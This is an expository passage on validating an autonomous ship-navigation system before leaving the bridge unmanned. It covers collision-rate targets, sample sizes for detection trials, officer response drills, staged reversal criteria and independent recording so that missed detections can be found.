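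Suppose a ship's bridge is unmanned, with an officer on call, and the flag state will accept one open-ocean collision per 1,000 ship-years. Each ship-year includes 200 days in the open ocean. At 400 encounters a year, that is one collision per 400,000 encounters. If one dangerous manoeuvre in 100 leads to a collision, because the other ship usually prevents it, the system can be allowed one dangerous manoeuvre per 4,000 encounters. Showing that the system meets this limit takes 12,000 encounters without a dangerous manoeuvre, or 30 ship-years. Using collisions alone would take 3,000 ship-years.

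The saving depends on the one-in-100 figure, which the owner would have to support with evidence. It may be reasonable for large ships with alert crews. A small boat lying still with its crew asleep will do nothing to avoid the ore carrier, so almost every failure to detect it on a collision course could kill somebody. The owner therefore needs separate trials with real small boats, at night and in the roughest sea the operational envelope allows. If the system detects the boat in time on all of 300 independent passes, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the ship meets such boats.

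Unannounced night drills should test how quickly the officer on call can respond. If the officer reaches the bridge and understands the traffic within nine minutes in all 60 drills, at most about 5% of future calls are likely to take longer. The average response time is not enough, for the reason the survey of master mariners showed. The ship also needs a fallback for the slower calls, and a way to recognise lights, shapes, sound signals and distress calls without an officer on the bridge.

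| Stage | Finding that should reverse it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves each manoeuvre | Officers accept deliberately wrong proposals almost as often as good ones | The system stops making proposals and only records its decisions |
| Officer supervises | The system makes a dangerous manoeuvre within its envelope, and the supervisor does not stop it | Officers approve each manoeuvre again until engineers find and fix the cause |
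| Bridge is unmanned | The ship passes close to an object it did not detect, or an officer on call arrives too late and the fallback does not cover the delay | An officer returns to the bridge |

If a fault leads the owner to put officers back into a decision on one ship, the owner should do the same on every ship with the same software, because the others probably share the fault. Officers should also return to the bridge after a major update until the new version has been tested on the saved encounters and has run for a short supervised period.

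The finding in the last row is the most likely to send the officer back to the bridge, but it is hard to make once the bridge is unmanned. An officer on the bridge may see a boat that the system missed. With nobody there, the boat is absent from the system's list of detected objects, and the log shows nothing unusual. The owner therefore needs an independent recording, such as unprocessed radar and thermal video, and people ashore who regularly check samples of it. Otherwise, nobody would discover that the system was missing boats until there was a collision.
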